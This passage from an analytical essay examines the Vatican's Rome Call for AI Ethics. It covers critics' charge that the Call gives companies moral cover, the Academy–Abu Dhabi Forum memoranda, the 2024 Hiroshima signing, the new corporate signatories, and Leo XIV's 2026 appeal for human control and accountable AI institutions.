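Religious leaders may also be poor substitutes for the people AI affects. Meghan Sullivan, a Catholic philosopher, says that technology executives treat Catholicism as a stand-in for the concerns of ordinary people, according to Religion Watch. Erin Green, a theologian at the Christian peace movement Pax Christi, asked the June 2023 conference who was missing from the room, and named women, Indigenous people, refugees and children. Her question also applies to the Vatican event, where all three religious signatories and the company and FAO speakers were men, and only one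 of the five lecturers was a woman. Francis spoke up for asylum seekers, but the organisers' programme lists no speaker from a refugee group.

### The charge of moral cover

Critics had accused corporate AI ethics initiatives of hypocrisy well before 2023. Axios quoted Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review, who had warned in 2019 of "ethics-washing", in which superficial promises replace genuine action. It also quoted Whittaker of New York University's AI Now Institute, who said specificity was critical for tackling AI's harms. The Next Web reported accusations that such initiatives help companies deflect criticism and ward off government regulation.

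The Rome Call had religious critics as well as secular ones. AI and Faith, an American think tank, published an analysis that sorted statements on AI ethics into more than 40 categories of principle and found many of those categories missing from the Call. The analysis also contrasted the Call's lack of sanctions with the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, which cover audits, the reporting of negative effects, and redress.

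Religious partners could make such cover more effective. A company criticized for selling facial recognition to the police could point to a photograph of its president with the pope, a rabbi and a sheikh. Elias Wachtel made a similar point in The Atlantic in April 2026, as quoted by Religion Watch. He wrote that talks with the Vatican could help Silicon Valley's leaders repair their "dismal reputation", and that photographs with Francis had become a rite of passage for chief executives. He thought the Church also gained, because scandal and secularism had weakened its moral authority and advising the industry could help it regain influence. The contacts he described began in 2016 with the Minerva Dialogues, the Vatican's annual closed-door meetings with technologists. According to The Atlantic, the first was held at the church where Galileo had renounced his astronomy in 1633.

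According to the RenAIssance Foundation, IBM's John Kelly said in 2020 that society would trust AI more when people saw it "being built on a foundation of ethics". A company can reasonably want trust if it deserves it, but the Rome Call gives the public no way to find out whether it does.

Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, defended the text to Religion News Service in 2024. She said that nobody had written it from the viewpoint of one religion, and that Catholicism and other faiths shared its "human-centric" values. This is a good reply to the fear that the Vatican is imposing Catholic morality on engineers. It doesn't answer the charge that the Call gives companies moral cover, and may even strengthen that charge, because a company can easily sign a text that suits everyone without changing what it does. Rossi also said that clients increasingly wanted reassurance about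 bias, discrimination and privacy. That gives IBM a commercial reason to address these problems, though its well-known signature on the Call may be enough for some clients.

Benanti gave a different defence in the Financial Times' *How the Catholic Church views AI*, writing that very different religions had signed because they shared concerns about what AI would do to humanity. The joint declaration is better evidence of their good faith because it called voluntary regulation insufficient, which religious bodies trying to help companies avoid regulation would hardly have done. This clears the religious bodies of that part of the charge, but not the companies, which had not joined them in any such statement.

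Religious communities could also use their numbers against a company that broke its promises. John Wyatt, a professor of ethics, told the June 2023 conference that many believers work in the technology industry and could use their "collective muscle", although companies often dismiss individual employees who object. Bor thought that believers, as consumers, could refuse to give AI their attention and intimacy on any terms. If rabbis, imams and priests were willing to criticise a company by name, its signature on the Rome Call would protect it less and would give critics a standard to quote. The Rome Call does not ask religious signatories to do this, and it is awkward for them to criticise companies that help to finance or promote a project they share.

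## What followed, from May 2023 to November 2026

### The first memorandum between the Academy and the Forum

In May 2023, four months after the signing at the Casina Pio IV, Paglia travelled to Abu Dhabi and met Abdallah bin Bayyah. During the visit, the Academy and the Forum signed a memorandum of understanding, which usually records what two parties intend to do without creating legal duties.

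Reports differ on what the agreement covered. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat describes a partnership on ethical issues in research and development, which could cover medicine, the Academy's traditional field, as well as AI. The news agency ANI reports that Paglia came to sign an agreement that focused on AI systems and aimed to promote tolerance and dialogue. At the meeting, Paglia also praised the Emirati model of tolerance as one other nations should learn from.

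The Chief Rabbinate was not a party to the memorandum. Its delegation met the Holy See that month, when their bilateral commission resumed its work, so the Vatican was dealing with its Jewish and Muslim partners separately.

### The Hiroshima signing

Leaders of Eastern religions signed the Rome Call at an event in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024, a year later than Paglia had announced. In May 2024, the Emirati newspaper Aletihad reported on the preparations in *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace discusses preparations for conference on AI* (2024), but gave no reason for the delay.

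The Academy, the Forum and the Rabbinate's commission for interreligious relations organised the event with Religions for Peace Japan, part of an international interfaith network. They chose Hiroshima, which an American atomic bomb destroyed in 1945, as a "testament to the consequences of destructive technology", according to the Holy See Press Office.

The Forum also had a diplomatic reason to value the location. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process to agree on guidance for companies developing advanced AI. Aletihad described the conference as part of that process, although all four organisers were religious bodies. Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah stressed that the UAE was the only Arab country in the process's group of supporting states. He said the Forum's work on the Rome Call reflected the vision of the country's leadership. The report came from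 WAM, the Emirati state news agency, which had an interest in presenting the event this way.

The organisers counted eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories, thirteen nations and more than 150 participants. Representatives of the Japanese government, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco watched the signing in the Peace Memorial Park. The Holy See Press Office gave Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith as examples of the Eastern religions involved. Religions for Peace Japan's version of the release gives a different set of examples, leaving out Zoroastrianism and adding Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism.

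Francis said in a message that recognising the "cultural riches of peoples and religions" in the regulation of AI was key to the participants' success. The new signatories nevertheless endorsed the existing 2020 text. The organisers put their additions in separate documents, a Hiroshima Addendum and the Hiroshima Appeal.

On the first day, the Holy See Press Office published a statement that gave a reason for bringing so many religions together. It describes AI as a tool that people must guide towards the good from the design stage, and calls this work a shared effort in which "we can rediscover real brotherhood". In January 2023 Francis had put fraternity before the work on AI.

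### The Hiroshima Appeal and the war in Gaza

The four organisers presented the Hiroshima Appeal on the second day. They repeated that people must use AI only for the good of humanity and the planet. They also urged the international community to settle every conflict peacefully, so that all armed conflicts would cease immediately.

The Appeal's call to end all wars went well beyond the Rome Call, which mentions international peace once, in a sentence about digital security, and does not mention weapons. But it gives little guidance on AI while wars continue. Suppose an army uses a program to pick bombing targets and an officer has twenty seconds to approve each one. The Appeal implies that the bombing should stop, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to decide whether to work on the program and needs to know whether twenty seconds is enough. Francis had been more specific a month earlier,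 when he told the G7's leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

The war in Gaza had begun nine months before the event. The Rabbinate's commission and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace were still among the organisers, and they presented the Appeal together. The press office's summary of the Appeal does not mention a particular war.

### New signatories and the evidence of practical effect

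Companies also signed the Rome Call outside the interfaith events. Cisco, which makes network equipment, joined in 2024, the same year as Justin Welby. Qualcomm, which designs chips for phones and other devices, signed on 13 June 2025, according to the Rome Call website. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, followed on 27 October.

Pegoraro had by then succeeded Paglia as president of both the Academy and the RenAIssance Foundation. In the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce firma la Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), he said the new signature mattered because the task was to apply ethics in developing AI, as well as state abstract principles. That is a reasonable test, but it means different things for the two companies.

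Qualcomm can make its chips secure and reliable, but other companies write the programs that run on them, so it has little control over whether a bank's lending program treats applicants fairly. The Rome Call applies more directly to Salesforce, which sells AI agents that deal with its clients' customers. For instance, the Call requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine, and a customer can check whether a chatbot identifies itself.

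Other commitments are harder to check. In the promoters' summary of the Call, which Religions for Peace Japan reprinted, signatories ask for AI whose "sole goal" is neither to raise profits nor to gradually replace workers. The word "sole" greatly weakens this commitment. A company that replaced a thousand support workers with chatbots could still meet this wording by saying it also wanted to answer customers faster.

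To show that the Rome Call changed a company's conduct, one would need to find a decision that the company would not have made without signing. The best candidate among the first signatories is IBM, which told members of the US Congress in June 2020 that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. IBM had signed the Call less than four months earlier, and facial recognition is the one technology that the Call singles out for new regulation.

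However, IBM's chief executive announced the decision in a letter about racial justice, two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd. Amazon had not signed the Rome Call, but the same week it suspended police use of its facial recognition software for a year. The Call may have made IBM's decision easier, but the protests against the police explain both companies' decisions better.

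The Rome Call's effect on Microsoft is also hard to isolate, because the company had published six AI principles in 2018, two years before the Call's launch: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These match the Call's six almost one for one. If Microsoft later tested a product for bias, an outsider could hardly tell whether it was following the Call or its own policy.

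The effect on the promoters' own work is easier to see. The RenAIssance Foundation made an agreement with the UN's University for Peace, which Ciucci presented in Rome on 14 March 2026. The University for Peace, the Academy and the Pontifical Lateran University then invited scholars to submit papers on AI and peace. In May 2026 the Academy held a conference on AI and human dignity with the consulting firm Deloitte. According to Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026), the archbishop told the audience that the Rome Call found "very strong confirmation" in the current debate about AI, governance and work. That debate may confirm that the Call covered the right subjects in 2020, but it isn't evidence that signatories acted on them.

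### Leo XIV's appeal for institutions

Francis died in April 2025. His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to AI and the human person, and returned to its themes on 30 October 2026 at a meeting the Academy organised. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* describes his audience as scientists in the field. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) told them that they seemed to share a certain unease, because people recognised the right direction but were not doing enough to move in it.

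He began by rejecting the idea that AI's future is already fixed. He said people have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and, where necessary, refuse them. He warned that those who see AI as a race to win may forget the people left behind, and he valued a reliable system above a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. His view is stricter than that of the Rome Call, which requires AI systems to work reliably but does not discuss giving up power in exchange for control.

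Leo then argued that machines are tools, not persons. He quoted his encyclical, which says that AI systems have no body, do not experience joy or pain, and do not know love, friendship or responsibility from within. Weisz had made a similar distinction in 2023, when he said that intelligence is not what makes a human being. Leo used this distinction to oppose giving AI systems rights or legal personality, which he thought could hide human responsibility and leave victims to confront a faceless entity. For example, if a delivery robot were a legal person and injured a pedestrian, its maker might tell her to sue the robot, which would have no assets.

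His third point developed Francis's warning about asylum. Leo said that a person on a list of suspects or in a border-control database risks becoming mere data. He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must therefore remain under human control that is "effective, informed and responsible". This standard excludes some arrangements in which a human is involved only in name, such as an official approving four hundred of a program's recommendations a day without time to read the files. Leo applied the same reasoning to war and encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva that November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers' summary of the Hiroshima Appeal contains no request to governments as specific as this.

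He also asked for a fair distribution of AI's benefits, especially to those in greatest need. His last point, which he called perhaps the most urgent, was that people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI and now need institutions that can put them into practice, above all effective international ones. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability mechanisms, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm.

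Leo's proposal goes further than the Rome Call. Suppose a border agency's program wrongly matches a traveller to a suspect, and officers detain her for two days. Under the Call's "duty of explanation", she should learn the logic behind the match. Under Leo's proposal, she could also contest the result and receive compensation, and an independent body could inspect the program. The organisers of the 2023 event had already called for international regulation in their joint declaration, but Leo described more exactly what it should provide.

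His diagnosis also applies to the Academy's own method. If the principles are already familiar, collecting more signatures does little to supply what is missing unless signatories also agree to let somebody check what they do.

### The 2026 talks and the second memorandum

The Academy and the Forum had meanwhile resumed their own partnership. Pegoraro and Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah met at the Vatican and discussed new cooperation in research, education, leadership development and international dialogue, according to Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican’s Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026), published on 2 June. Both sides wanted global ethical frameworks for AI. WAM also supplied this report, and again presented the talks as part of the UAE president's vision.

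In July the Forum also signed a memorandum with Religions for Peace (2026) to prepare that organisation's 11th World Assembly in 2027. The Japanese co-organiser of the Hiroshima event belongs to the Religions for Peace network.

The Academy and the Forum signed their second memorandum in Abu Dhabi on 16 November 2026. The Rome Call website gives its purpose as strengthening their cooperation on the ethical challenges of AI, with interreligious dialogue at the centre. This is narrower than the 2023 memorandum as Asharq Al-Awsat described it, which covered research and development in general. But ANI's description of the 2023 memorandum already mentioned both AI and dialogue, and compared with that, little has changed except that the two bodies have now worked together for three years.

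The Chief Rabbinate of Israel is not one of the two signatories, but this is weak evidence that it has left the project. It was not a party to the 2023 memorandum either, and its commission still helped organise the Hiroshima event the following year.
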